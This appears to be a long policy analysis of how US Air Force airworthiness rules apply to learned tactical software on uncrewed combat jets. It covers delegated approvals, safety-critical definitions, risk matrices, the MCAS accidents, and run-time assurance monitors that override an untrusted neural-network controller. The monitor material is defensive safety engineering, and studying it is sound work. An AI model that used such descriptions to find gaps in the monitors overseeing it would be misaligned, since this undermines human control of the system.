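| Related, non-reportable | An airworthiness plan, certification basis and compliance report for the change | A delegated official |
| Related, reportable | The same documents | The technical airworthiness authority |

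The first row differs greatly from the other two. For an unrelated change, the official's signature completes the airworthiness process. The program must keep its records and supporting data, but the signed document need not explain the reasoning.

### Who signs

The technical airworthiness authority formally decides whether a modification is reportable, but in practice it delegates much of this work to the chief engineers of aircraft programs and the directors of engineering above them. The decision determines who approves everything that follows. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Planning* (2021), the technical authority issues the release for an aircraft's first flight, while a non-reportable modification can fly on an equivalent local release.

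Delegation makes sense because a program's chief engineer knows the aircraft far better than a central office does, and the office could not examine every changed bracket and line of code in the fleet. But a chief engineer with delegated authority may also decide that the program's own update needs no review. Specialists still see a compliance report that contains a mistake, but they receive no report at all if the chief engineer wrongly finds a change unrelated to airworthiness.

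As a partial safeguard, the Air Force lets a delegated official treat a non-reportable change as reportable, for example because the program is complex or lacks qualified engineers, but not the reverse. Bulletin 120B has no such rule for the earlier decision on whether a change is related. It recommends consulting engineers with recognized airworthiness expertise about the hazards, but only after a change has been judged related.

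The U.S. Air Force also requires accreditation for delegated officials. The audits and annual reports mostly come after decisions have been made. Directors of engineering must list every relatedness and reportability decision in their annual reports. A yearly list is adequate for hardware that changes once every several years. If a CCA unit received new mission software every working day, the list would have about 250 entries for that software alone, and the unit would have flown nearly all of those versions before anyone at the center read the list.

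### Three updates to one aircraft

This example uses an invented aircraft and invented numbers. A CCA already has a flight release and flies with a crewed fighter. In one week its program receives new target priorities, a retrained formation policy and a higher limit on how hard the jet may turn.

Under the new priorities, the mission software sends the jet after jamming aircraft first, instead of enemy fighters. The chief engineer checks the handbook for any criterion that somebody must verify again. The wing, the engine, the control laws and the way the missile leaves its rail are unchanged. If the old software could already pursue jammers, and the program has tested the jet on such routes, the engineer can reasonably call the change unrelated to airworthiness, and the jet could fly with the new ranking that afternoon.

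If jammers usually orbit low and far behind the front, the jet will spend more of its life at low altitude, where gusts load the wing harder. That is a change in mission usage, and somebody has to check how it affects the structure. The supplier's file looks the same in both cases, so the engineer has to ask the tacticians where the jet will go. Neither inquiry would necessarily reveal that the quickest route to a jammer crosses a friendly formation. The engineer would have to ask about that separately, and then decide which section of the handbook it belongs to.

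The retrained formation policy runs on the same code as before, with new weights that hold position more tightly in turns. The U.S. Air Force's older bulletin, from 2011, listed examples of changes that engineers could classify as airworthiness-related. Under avionics, it included changes to collision avoidance systems, "to include station keeping/formation flight." The service has since replaced that bulletin, and Bulletin 120B has no list of examples. The 2011 example may also have been intended for equipment that helps a crew hold position, since software that chooses the position itself was uncommon then. Even so, software that chooses where to fly affects the risk of collision at least as much as an instrument that displays the distance.

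To call this update unrelated, an engineer would therefore need to explain why formation-keeping no longer counts toward airworthiness. The best explanation would be that the flight autonomy has its own approved and tested separation monitor, and that the safety criteria apply to that monitor instead of the policy. Without such a monitor, calling the update unrelated would be hard to justify.

If the update is related, the engineers must rate its risk. A collision with the crewed fighter could kill the pilot, so the severity is at the top of the scale. Probability is harder to judge because the new policy hasn't been tested yet. The old policy may have flown 400 hours without coming closer than 300 feet, but it flew them with the old weights. The engineers would struggle to justify a rating below serious, so the update would go to the technical airworthiness authority.

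With an approved separation monitor, the engineer could cite the monitor's evidence, rate the risk lower and keep the decision with a delegated official. Two competent engineers could still disagree, because the evidence may show only that the monitor stopped the old policy from closing in, not that it will stop a new one that approaches faster or from another angle.

The higher turn limit, a change to flight autonomy, is the clearest case. The flight software used to soften any requested turn above 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and the aircraft maker raises that limit to 6 g. A programmer changes only one number, but the change is related to airworthiness because engineers must check the structure and the jet's handling at the higher load.

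The 5 g limit may also be a restriction in the jet's flight release. If so, the US Air Force says only the official who approved the restriction, or someone higher, can approve its removal. A delegated official can remove a restriction that a delegate imposed, using a non-reportable assessment, if removing it doesn't create a serious or high risk. If the technical authority imposed the restriction, the program must send the airworthiness office a written request, a draft of the new approval, an updated assessment and proof that someone has accepted the risks.

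The amount of code changed is therefore a poor predictor of how much review a change gets. The one-number change almost certainly gets a full review, while the policy's many thousands of new weights get one only if an engineer connects them to a criterion. In 2011 the U.S. Air Force warned that a small modification might have "a subtle but critical impact" and a large one might have none. It added that no "cookbook" would let a novice make the decision.

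The updates also interact. The engineer may have judged the new priorities harmless when the flight software reduced every turn above 5 g. With the higher limit, the same priorities can lead to sharper turns toward a target or the jet's lead aircraft. Under the 2011 bulletin, engineers were to consider how a change interacts with other approved and planned changes, and Bulletin 120B calls for a hazard assessment of the "entire modification effort." Neither bulletin makes clear which updates a program should count as one effort when six companies are sending it new versions.

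### What has changed since 2024

The Air Force has been making airworthiness decisions faster, mostly by moving them to other officials. With its April 2024 guidance memorandum, the Department of the Air Force published a white paper describing three routes: one for major acquisition programs, one for contractor-owned aircraft and one for experiments. A program can use more than one route or switch between them.

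The experimentation route matters most for learned tactics. The department sorts experimental programs by the quality of the available data and the purpose of the experiment, which determines how rigorous the assessment will be. The organization that runs the experiment, such as the Air Force Test Center or the Air Force Research Laboratory, assesses the aircraft, accepts the risk and approves the flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory already had procedures for authorizing flights of its own research aircraft under delegated authority. A promising experiment can later move to the major-program route, where it would undergo the normal review.

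The memorandum also loosened the wording on exceptions. The 2022 instruction let the technical authority change the standard process "by exception" and told chief engineers to put their justification in the airworthiness plan. It also warned that short timelines, limited data or too few experts would make an assessment less than comprehensive. The memorandum removed the phrase "by exception," the requirement for chief engineers and the warning. However, the U.S. Air Force still separately requires airworthiness plans to justify departures from the standard process.

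A lighter assessment, leading to a special flight release, already existed for unusual cases. Examples in the U.S. Air Force's *Non-Standard Airworthiness Assessment* (2023) include experimental programs with limited testing and the first fielding of urgently needed equipment. Assessors go through each relevant subsection of the handbook, look for hazards in whatever data exist, rate the risks and recommend restrictions. They don't check the design against a certification basis.

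This review is shallower, but it suits learned software in one respect. The program must list any additional technical areas that affect flight safety, and the Air Force gives new technologies and capabilities as examples. A learned formation policy would clearly belong on that list. The assessors could then ask how the policy might affect the lead aircraft without first agreeing on a standard for neural networks. The technical authority approves the assessors, unless it has delegated that task, so the process keeps some independence.

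The T-7A training jet suggests that a program can update software quickly while staying inside the airworthiness process. The Department of the Air Force reported a 77% improvement in the jet's timelines for software block updates after the program adopted part of the contractor-owned route. Block updates are planned releases that don't come daily, but the result still weakens the claim that fast updates require an exemption.

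The memorandum was valid for at most a year, and the June 2025 rewrite of DAFI 62-601 now governs, so the current wording may differ from the 2022 provisions. According to AFACPO, a website that summarizes Air Force publications, the rewrite requires independent assessments of designs against airworthiness criteria, with approvals through the technical airworthiness authority, and covers design, production, operations and maintenance, as in 2022. The summary mentions no exemption for mission software, but it is far too short to rule one out. Dayton Aerospace lists Bulletin 120B as current alongside the new instruction, which suggests that the screening test still applies.

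New software often flies first at the Air Force Test Center. Under the center's instruction AFTCI 62-602, its chief engineers sort temporary test modifications into the same three groups, a task the Department of the Air Force delegates to them. They sign off on unrelated changes themselves, and the center's director of engineering reviews those decisions at least once a year. Reportable changes go back to the aircraft's program office. For a related but non-reportable change, the chief engineer decides whether the jet can fly under its existing release or needs a new one.

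The center's September 2025 memorandum let its chief engineers sign some flight releases. It expired in September 2026 unless the center renewed it or added it to the instruction. Even under the memorandum, the director might have had to sign the release for a learned policy, because learned designs typically don't meet some of the handbook's expectations for software.

The center's instruction and Bulletin 120B rate risk differently. Under the instruction, when a non-reportable modification fails to comply with a section of the handbook, the chief engineer fills in a form with a hazard rating that takes mitigations into account, whereas Bulletin 120B uses the unmitigated risk. In a test of a retrained formation policy, a large separation distance or an operator ready to take over could lower the instruction's rating without affecting the bulletin's. The center wrote its instruction in 2020,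 and the service's newer rules should prevail, but a test team working from the older form could reach a different answer.

### What approvals do the CCA prototypes have?

Under the general rules, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A should each have a military flight release, because both are in developmental flight test. US Air Force rules require the release to refer to the airworthiness assessment, the risk acceptance, the test plans, the technical manuals and a document that identifies every configuration covered and its intended use.

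One approval can cover several configurations if engineers assessed them all, so the rules could allow Anduril's mid-flight switch from one company's mission autonomy to another's. Either the jet's release already covered both products, or an official had to screen the addition before the flight. The jet could not properly have flown with software that nobody had considered.

The rules don't establish how closely anyone reviewed the mission software. The US Air Force requires a new approval when the documented configuration changes, so whether an update needs one depends largely on how the configuration document describes the software. If the document names an exact software version, each daily update changes the configuration. If it describes any A-GRA-compliant software operating behind certain limits, suppliers could send new versions for months without changing the document. The second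 approach would give the Air Force most of what it wants from separation, but the safety of each version would depend on whether engineers chose the right limits.

The general rules also don't establish whether the prototypes' releases are standard or special, who signed them, how far the jets must stay from crewed aircraft, or whether an engineer classified the mission autonomy as related to airworthiness. The phrase "Tailored Airworthiness" in the Air Force's 2026 briefing on the program is compatible with almost any answer. The 2024 white paper doesn't answer these questions either. It names the T-7 and the MQ-9B, a large drone, as users of the major-program route and mentions a third program without identifying it.

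The production order of June 2026 brings the program closer to having to decide how much of the mission software belongs in the configuration that each jet must match. That configuration is defined by a type certificate or an operational flight release. The US Air Force expects a program to have one of these before dedicated operational testing or delivery for first operational use.

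## When does a tactical function become a safety-of-flight function?

An engineer who screens new mission software has to connect it to an airworthiness criterion, which is easiest if the software supports a safety-critical function. The Air Force classifies a function by what happens when it goes wrong, not by its purpose. People who want to leave tactical software out of the review say it doesn't support a safety-critical function because keeping the jet in the air is the flight software's job, but that argument is about purpose.

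### How direct is "directly"?

The US Air Force defines a safety-critical function as one whose failure or incorrect operation "will directly result in a mishap of either Catastrophic or Critical severity." The same definition appears in MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), the Department of Defense standard for finding hazards in military equipment and rating their risk. Neither document defines "directly."

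A function can be safety-critical even if another component carries out its commands. Flight control laws only send signals to actuators, and nobody doubts that they are safety-critical. A narrow reading that counts only the last function before a crash would wrongly exclude them. It would also exclude mission autonomy, which sends a position to flight autonomy, because it would treat flight autonomy as the cause of any collision that occurs when it flies the jet there.

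A better reading is that a function leads directly to a mishap if nothing else in the design would stop its error. If mission autonomy picks a point 50 feet from the lead fighter and flight autonomy accurately flies there, nothing has stopped the error. If an independent monitor would have rejected that point, a collision would require a second failure, and "directly" would be a less accurate description.

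Some optional guidance in MIL-STD-882E supports the broader reading. A software defect gets the highest risk rating under this guidance if it can lead directly to a catastrophic or critical mishap, or if it leaves no working independent interlock (a safeguard that blocks a dangerous action) to prevent one. The guidance covers how to rate defects, not how to classify functions, so it doesn't settle the question.

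The term "incorrect operation" is also hard to apply to a learned policy. A pump operates incorrectly if it delivers less pressure than its specification requires, but a learned policy can work exactly as built and still choose a dangerous position. Engineers can call that choice incorrect only if it violates a written requirement, such as staying at least 300 feet from the lead aircraft. Without one, the supplier can reply that the policy did what its training made it do.

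MIL-STD-882E also has a looser term, "safety-critical item," for hardware or software that could "potentially contribute" to a catastrophic or critical hazard. Mission autonomy easily meets that definition. But the Air Force's airworthiness glossary doesn't include the term, so a system safety engineer could call the software safety-critical while an airworthiness engineer finds that it performs no safety-critical function. Under the Air Force's screening test for modifications, a hazard identified only through system safety doesn't bring a modification into airworthiness review.

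### Tracing what a function depends on

Engineers trace each safety-critical function through the aircraft with a thread analysis. The thread is the set of components and the connections between them that the function needs to work. The US Air Force uses the analysis to check that engineers have identified all the supporting equipment, understand how it fits together and have tested it end to end.

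In a simple design, the thread for the function "keep a safe distance from the lead aircraft" starts with the lead's navigation equipment and the data link that sends the lead's position. It continues through the CCA's navigation equipment, mission autonomy, the A-GRA interface and flight autonomy, and ends at the actuators and engine. Mission autonomy belongs on the thread because the function can't work without it.

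Tracing the whole thread can expose errors that separate tests miss. Suppose the data link delivers the lead aircraft's position a quarter of a second late, and the mission autonomy software treats it as current. At 800 feet per second, the lead is 200 feet ahead of the position the software uses, yet the data link and the autonomy software could each pass their own tests.

The result of a thread analysis depends on which functions the program lists at the start. If the list contains only "control the aircraft's attitude" and "supply thrust," mission autonomy is on neither thread, because the jet can do both with the tactical software switched off. If the list also includes "keep a safe distance from other aircraft," the same software is on a thread. A program could therefore do the analysis correctly and never examine mission autonomy. Public accounts of the CCA don't show which functions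 are on its list.

### Does losing an empty jet count?

A function is safety-critical only if the mishap is also severe enough. Bulletin 150B, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020), uses the same four severity categories as MIL-STD-882E. A mishap falls into a category if it meets the criterion in either column of the table below, or the one for environmental damage, which the table omits.

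| Severity | Harm to people | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in the hospital | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one workday | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no workdays | Under $100,000 |

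DefenseScoop's *Air Force wants to procure first CCA drones in 2027* (2026) reports that former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall first estimated a price of about $30 million per CCA. The price may now be lower. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* reports Colonel Timothy Helfrich's statement that the service was beating Kendall's goal, and gives a notional price just below $25 million. At either price, the cost of losing an empty CCA is enough to make the crash catastrophic.

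Losing even a cheaper jet is severe enough to make a function safety-critical. Estimates for the CCA have gone as low as $5 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'*. The Valkyrie, a competing combat drone from Kratos, costs $6 million to $8 million (Trevithick, 2026, *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each*). Losing a jet at those prices would be critical instead of catastrophic, but either category is enough. A jet would have to cost less than $1 million for its loss to rank below critical.

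This is an awkward fit for a program whose aircraft are meant to be cheap enough to risk. The Department of Defense lets programs use other severity definitions if officials formally approve them, so the Air Force could set a higher monetary threshold for expendable jets. A May 2026 safety supplement for the Air Force's Arnold engineering complex, for example, has its own version of the risk matrix (Department of the Air Force, 2026). But a higher threshold wouldn't lower the severity of a formation collision that could kill a pilot, because one pilot's death is catastrophic whatever the aircraft cost.

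### How likely is the mishap?

Bulletin 150B measures probability per flight hour or per sortie and combines it with severity as follows.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
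| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard rate that looks tolerable in testing can look bad in service. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center gives the example of a hazard that destroys an aircraft once every 100,000 flight hours. A 100-hour test program has about a one in a thousand chance of losing a jet to it. A fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year would lose one jet a year on average.

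Test hours alone can't show that a learned policy belongs near the bottom of the table. If a policy flies n hours without a mishap, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that its mishap rate is below about 3/n per hour. For 400 hours, that limit is one in 133, which is still in the top row. Showing a rate below one in a million per hour would take about three million hours without a mishap, all flown with the same policy in representative conditions.

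A low probability doesn't stop a function from being safety-critical, because the definition mentions only severity. Bulletin 150B also states that the Air Force doesn't use this risk process to influence design requirements such as those for safety-critical functions. A program can cite a small chance of collision when it asks an official to accept the risk, but not to justify designing the formation software to a lower standard.

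These thresholds seem to have survived Change 1, the latest change to the standard. Change 1 (Department of Defense, *Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023) mainly added requirements on civilian harm, and the list of changes in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) doesn't mention the severity or risk tables. A larger revision, MIL-STD-882F, was still awaiting a decision when *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the current text. The Arnold supplement still cited MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 in May 2026. Bulletin 150B is older than the Air Force's 2025 rewrite of its airworthiness instruction, so a newer edition could contain different numbers.

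### How much control does the software have?

For software, the Department of Defense considers severity together with how much control the software has over hazardous equipment. It doesn't rely on severity and probability alone because engineers can't estimate software's chance of failure from historical data, as they can for a pump. Severity and degree of control determine an index from 1 to 5, which sets the level of rigor, meaning how deeply engineers must analyze and test the software.

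| Software control category | What it means | Index if catastrophic | Index if critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Nothing else can safely detect the problem and step in | 1 | 1 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Something else must complete the command, and redundant independent protections cover each hazard | 2 | 3 |
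| 4 Influential | The software informs operators, who don't have to act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | The software neither controls safety-related equipment nor supplies safety-related information | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the program must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 does not require the code analysis, and index 3 does not require the design analysis either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work once engineers have confirmed that the software has no effect on safety.

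"Autonomous" is used here in an unusual sense, for software that nothing else can stop in time, however simple or clever its decisions are. Ten lines of hand-written code can be autonomous, and a neural network is semi-autonomous if a good monitor can stop it in time.

The catastrophic column weakens the case for separation. Adding one monitor moves the tactical software from category 1 to category 2, but the index stays at 1, so software that could kill the lead pilot still needs the full set of analyses. If the worst outcome is the loss of an $8 million empty jet, the mishap is classed as critical. Adding the monitor then moves the index from 1 to 2, and the program can skip the code analysis.

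Having flight autonomy complete every command meets only part of the category 3 description. A program would also need redundant, independent protections against each hazardous condition, including collision.

If a program leaves the index 1 tasks incomplete, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager then decides whether to fund the missing work or prepare a formal request for someone to accept the high risk. Learned software can therefore legitimately fly without the missing work if an official formally accepts the risk.

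Completing the tasks may not give much confidence either, because a neural network's code reveals little about how the jet will fly. Green (2023) points out in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* that MIL-STD-882E contains no guidance on machine learning, and quotes the cover letter of a January 2021 draft of MIL-STD-882F, which called the existing guidance "woefully lacking." The draft's criticality matrix for AI was unfinished.

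*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) reported that the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command had begun to rewrite its software safety regulation, with planned changes to the criteria for severity, software control and level of rigor. The office evidently expects mission software to go through safety certification, which is some evidence that a tactical purpose doesn't exempt software from it. However, the office's process approves equipment for soldiers to use and isn't an airworthiness review.

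### Holding formation near a crewed fighter

Mutuel recommends a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and each has a counterpart in formation flying:

- The lead turns toward the CCA, and the policy gives no command to move away.
- The policy commands a turn into the lead.
- The policy commands the right escape two seconds too late.
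- The policy closes on its assigned position and keeps closing after it arrives.

All of these can happen with every component in working order, so an analysis that looks only for failures could miss them.

A collision endangers the lead's pilot, any other crews in the formation and anyone under the wreckage. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center requires a severity rating to account for everyone exposed to the hazard, including uninvolved parties, so the collision is catastrophic even though the CCA has no crew. A collision between two uncrewed jets at $25 million each would also be catastrophic because of the financial loss.

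Responsibility is harder to assign, because the two aircraft have separate approvals and often separate program offices. The Air Force partly addresses this by requiring that assessments of serious and high risks summarize the views of other organizations that could lose people or equipment. A fighter wing would then be able to comment on the software in the uncrewed jets that fly beside it. But the requirement applies only after someone has identified the hazard and rated it serious or high.

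Formation-keeping would not be safety-critical if a separate, tested function kept the aircraft apart regardless of mission autonomy's outputs. That separate function would then be the safety-critical one. Distance could also help. If the CCA turned straight toward the lead from 30,000 feet away, closing at 500 feet per second, the crews and controllers would have a minute to react.

An instruction to stay five miles away would be a weak safeguard by itself, because the Department of Defense advises programs not to rely only on procedures and training against catastrophic or critical hazards. That distance would also rule out the close formation flying that raised the question. If a CCA flies a few hundred feet from a crewed fighter with no independent protection against collision, it is hard to see how formation-keeping could fall outside the definition.

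### Maneuvering hard near the ground or other aircraft

A policy that has learned to gain speed by diving can hit the ground without exceeding any airframe limit. A rough estimate of the height a jet needs to pull out of a dive is

height = V²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

where V is speed, γ is the dive angle, g is the acceleration of gravity and n is how many g the jet pulls. At 600 feet per second, in a 45-degree dive with a 5 g pull-out, the answer is about 800 feet. The jet is also losing about 420 feet of height every second. If the policy orders the pull-out at 1,000 feet, the jet clears the ground by about 200 feet. If it gives the order one second later, the jet crashes.

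Over the sea or an empty test range, only the jet is at risk, but its price is high enough for a crash to count as catastrophic or critical. Near a town, people on the ground are also at risk. In a practice dogfight, the opponent may be a friendly pilot, whose life depends on the policy keeping a safe distance. The unexpected turn that Search described was a mild case of the same hazard, since it risked a collision during ordinary flying within the jet's limits.

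A program could remove mission autonomy from the ground-collision thread if flight autonomy had a terrain map, calculated the recovery height and took control in time. Other aircraft are harder to avoid because, unlike terrain, they can't be mapped in advance, and another fighter can turn into the path of the recovery. A program could therefore have a good case that the tactical software isn't safety-critical for collisions with the ground but a poor case for collisions with other aircraft.

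The advocates of separation are right about some maneuvers. At 30,000 feet in otherwise empty airspace, a bad choice between turning left and right wastes fuel or loses a simulated fight. It won't cause a mishap as long as flight autonomy protects the airframe and keeps the jet above a minimum altitude and inside the empty airspace. The same policy can therefore perform a safety-critical function on one flight and not on another, so the airworthiness approval would have to state where the jet may use it.

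### Choosing a target

A bad choice of target can send the jet along a dangerous route or a missile toward the wrong aircraft. Airworthiness engineers treat these two dangers very differently.

The people at risk from a dangerous route are the crews whose airspace the jet crosses. If another function checks the route against terrain and traffic, a bad target choice only wastes a trip. Target choice is then not a safety-of-flight function, because safety depends on the route check. If one learned policy picks both the target and the route, the program can't separate the two as cleanly, and the whole policy belongs on the safety-critical thread.

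The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center says aircraft airworthiness (AW) covers the risk of carrying a weapon, and of firing or jettisoning it until it has safely separated from the aircraft. After that, the weapon is "no longer an aircraft AW issue," though it may have safety risks of its own. If a missile separates safely and then destroys an airliner, the aircraft has no airworthiness problem under Bulletin 150B.

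Civilian harm from targeting software can still be a safety matter. MIL-STD-882E counts unintentional deaths as mishaps, and the definition of civilian harm that Hales describes covers civilian casualties from military operations. Targeting software can therefore be safety-critical to a weapons engineer but not to an airworthiness engineer. The case for keeping mission software out of airworthiness review is strongest for targeting, provided that weapon reviews cover the harm.

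Software that recommends shots can still cause harm when a person must approve each one. If it recommends shooting a friendly aircraft, someone has to refuse. The recommendation therefore doesn't fit the influential category, which applies only if operators don't have to act to avoid a mishap. With several independent checks, it would fit category 3, which still calls for analysis of the requirements, architecture and design when the outcome could be catastrophic.

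### MCAS and the assumption that someone will step in

In most of these cases, the tactical function can be classed as not safety-critical only if something else catches its error in time. Boeing relied on a similar assumption when it developed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) for the 737 MAX airliner. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle.

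Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major," a civil category below hazardous and catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognize and counter the resulting stabilizer movement. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer but didn't reproduce the sensor failure that would trigger MCAS, or the other alarms that failure would cause. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In each, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly while the crew dealt with several warnings.

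During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A hazard rating is reliable only for the software version it describes, which matters for tactical software that may change daily.

A CCA program would repeat Boeing's mistake if it gave the formation policy a low rating because a monitor or human supervisor will intervene, and then tested that intervention under easy conditions. A harder test would use a fault that misleads both the policy and the monitor or supervisor. For example, if the lead jet's position arrives late, the policy and the monitor may both calculate that the jets are safely apart.

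The comparison fails in other respects. Engineers wrote MCAS's rules rather than training it, and it followed those rules using bad data. It also commanded a control surface directly, so nobody could have argued that it affected flight only indirectly, through other flight software. Most importantly, MCAS went through civil certification. It is evidence that reviewers can accept too low a rating, not that software can escape review, and it suggests that bringing mission autonomy into airworthiness review wouldn't by itself produce the right rating.

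### What the Air Force expects of learned software

The Air Force's guidance on learned software, Advisory AA-22-02 of October 2022, applies if the software supports a safety-critical function. The word "supports" helps critics, because software on a function's thread can support the function without having final authority over the controls. The Air Force calls such software "complex functions" and gives neural networks as an example, so a learned formation policy clearly fits the term.

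The advisory covers all Air Force air systems, including those of the Air National Guard and the Reserve, and it applies to every version of MIL-HDBK-516. It makes no exception for uncrewed or experimental aircraft. It mainly concerns the handbook's section on computer systems and software, but the Air Force warns that other sections may be affected, depending on what the software does. A formation policy could also be subject to the criteria on flight technology or avionics.

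The verification expectations that learned designs usually fail to meet come from a 2017 circular, AC-17-01. A program can address them by writing tailored standards and methods of compliance into its certification basis. A hypothetical standard might be that the policy never commands a position within 300 feet of the lead. The method of compliance might combine a large set of simulated encounters, flight tests at progressively closer distances and proof that a separate monitor works. The advisory provides no such standard, number of tests or acceptable error rate, so programs have to work these out with the Air Force's specialists.

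The advisory also has limited force. The US Air Force defines an airworthiness advisory as information that raises awareness of a flight safety issue, whereas a directive is mandatory, so a program would not break a rule merely by ignoring the advisory. But it was signed by the technical airworthiness authority, who also approves certification bases, so a program would be unwise to seek approval for a neural network without tailored standards.

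The advisory may no longer be in force. Dayton Aerospace hosts a copy, but the Air Force rewrote its airworthiness instruction in 2025 and could have changed its guidance on learned software since.

The 2022 advisory leaves each program to decide whether its software supports a safety-critical function. It mentions that developers also use learned software for "mission critical applications," but its recommendations don't cover them. If a program labels its formation policy mission-critical and leaves separation off its list of safety-critical functions, the recommendations don't apply, however close the jet flies to the lead aircraft.

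## Can certified flight software contain uncertified tactical software?

The main argument for leaving mission autonomy out of airworthiness review is containment, the claim that certified flight software will block a dangerous request no matter which software sent it. Run-time assurance is an established way to build this kind of protection, and F-16s already carry a version that stops pilots from flying into the ground. But preventing a collision with the ground is much easier than preventing a collision with another fighter or an attack on the wrong target.

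### How run-time assurance works

A run-time assurance system lets an untrusted controller fly the aircraft until its next command would be unsafe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, divide a typical system into the untrusted controller, a monitor, a decision rule and a trusted backup. The untrusted controller can be a person, a neural network or any software too complicated to verify fully.

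In a CCA, mission autonomy would be the untrusted controller, and flight autonomy could hold the other parts. Suppose a learned policy asks to fly to a point 50 feet from the lead fighter. Many times a second, the system could work through these steps:

1. Flight autonomy receives the request but doesn't act on it yet.
2. The monitor uses the positions and velocities of both jets to predict where the CCA would be a moment after it began to obey.
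3. Starting from that prediction, the monitor simulates the backup maneuver, such as a hard turn away from the lead.
4. If the simulated escape keeps the jets far enough apart and ends in clear air, the decision rule lets the request through. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while the jet can still escape.

The monitor doesn't use the policy's weights, so it works the same way whether the controller is a neural network, a set of hand-written rules or a pilot. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again when the untrusted controller changes. Their conclusion is the strongest technical support for the containment argument.

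Engineers can trust the backup because it only has to get the jet out of danger, not win a fight or stay in formation. Some designers verify the backup thoroughly before the flight. In other designs, the backup generates escape routes during the flight, and the system checks each one and keeps the last route that passed in case the backup fails to find another.

The monitor can also work at several levels of an uncrewed aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues show a nested design that separately protects the aircraft's stability, guidance commands, waypoints and assigned tasks. Flight autonomy that only limits hard turns has just the innermost protection, so it would still accept the point 50 feet from the lead. Public descriptions of A-GRA don't specify which of these protections a CCA must have.

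### Switching and correcting

When the policy outputs a dangerous command, the system can either replace it or adjust it. If the command is a steep bank toward the lead, a switching system discards it and flies the backup's hard turn in the other direction. A correcting system searches for the safe command closest to the original, which might be a much shallower bank toward the lead.

Switching is simpler to build and check, but the aircraft can jerk back and forth if the policy repeats the same command each time it regains control. Designers can reduce this by keeping the backup in control until the jet meets a separate release condition. Correction is smoother and interferes less with the mission, but it needs more computing power and a more demanding mathematical model of the aircraft.

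Both methods have to do more than enforce the written rule. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a wingman that must never come within 30 meters of its lead. A jet 31 meters away obeys that rule even if it is closing at 60 meters per second, but it can no longer avoid breaking it. The monitor must therefore keep the aircraft inside a smaller set of states, from which it can always recover. A state here includes speed and direction as well as position. If S is that smaller set and x(t) is the aircraft's state at time t, the condition is

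if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for every later time t

Mathematicians call this forward invariance. For a jet closing head-on with a fixed obstacle, S has a simple boundary. If s is the distance left before the jet breaks the rule, v is its speed and a is the hardest it can slow down, the jet can recover as long as

h = s − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

The quantity h is the spare distance. A switching system starts the backup just before h reaches zero. A correcting system solves a small optimization problem at each step:

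choose the command u that minimizes ‖u − u_requested‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −kh

The designer picks the positive constant k. If k is 1 per second and the jet has 20 meters to spare, the spare distance may shrink by up to 20 meters per second. With 5 meters to spare, it may shrink by only 5 meters per second, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The guarantee holds only if the jet can always carry out at least one command that satisfies the inequality, and a jet already turning as hard as it can may have no such command.

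The proof also applies to a model of the aircraft, which leaves out gusts that a real jet meets. Engineers can allow for gusts by setting a limit on the disturbance and requiring a safe recovery from every disturbance within it. They could treat the lead aircraft the same way, assuming it might turn in any direction at up to some number of g. The harder the turns they allow for, the smaller S becomes and the sooner the monitor has to step in.

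A jet also can't end its escape at rest, as a ground vehicle can, so it usually flies a holding circle in clear air instead. Engineers can reserve that air in advance over a test range, but in combat other aircraft may fly through it.

### The civil standard, ASTM F3269-21

Designers of uncrewed aircraft can use a voluntary standard for this approach, ASTM's F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), first issued in 2017. A paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the thinking behind the revision has co-authors from the Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, so interest in the method extends beyond companies that sell autonomy.

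ASTM adds an input manager to the usual parts to check incoming data before the monitor or the backup uses them. The designer must also set an inner boundary, which triggers the backup when crossed, and an outer boundary, beyond which the protection has failed. Once triggered, the backup may bring the aircraft back inside the inner boundary and return control to the untrusted function, or it may have to keep control for the rest of the flight, which ASTM still counts as safe.

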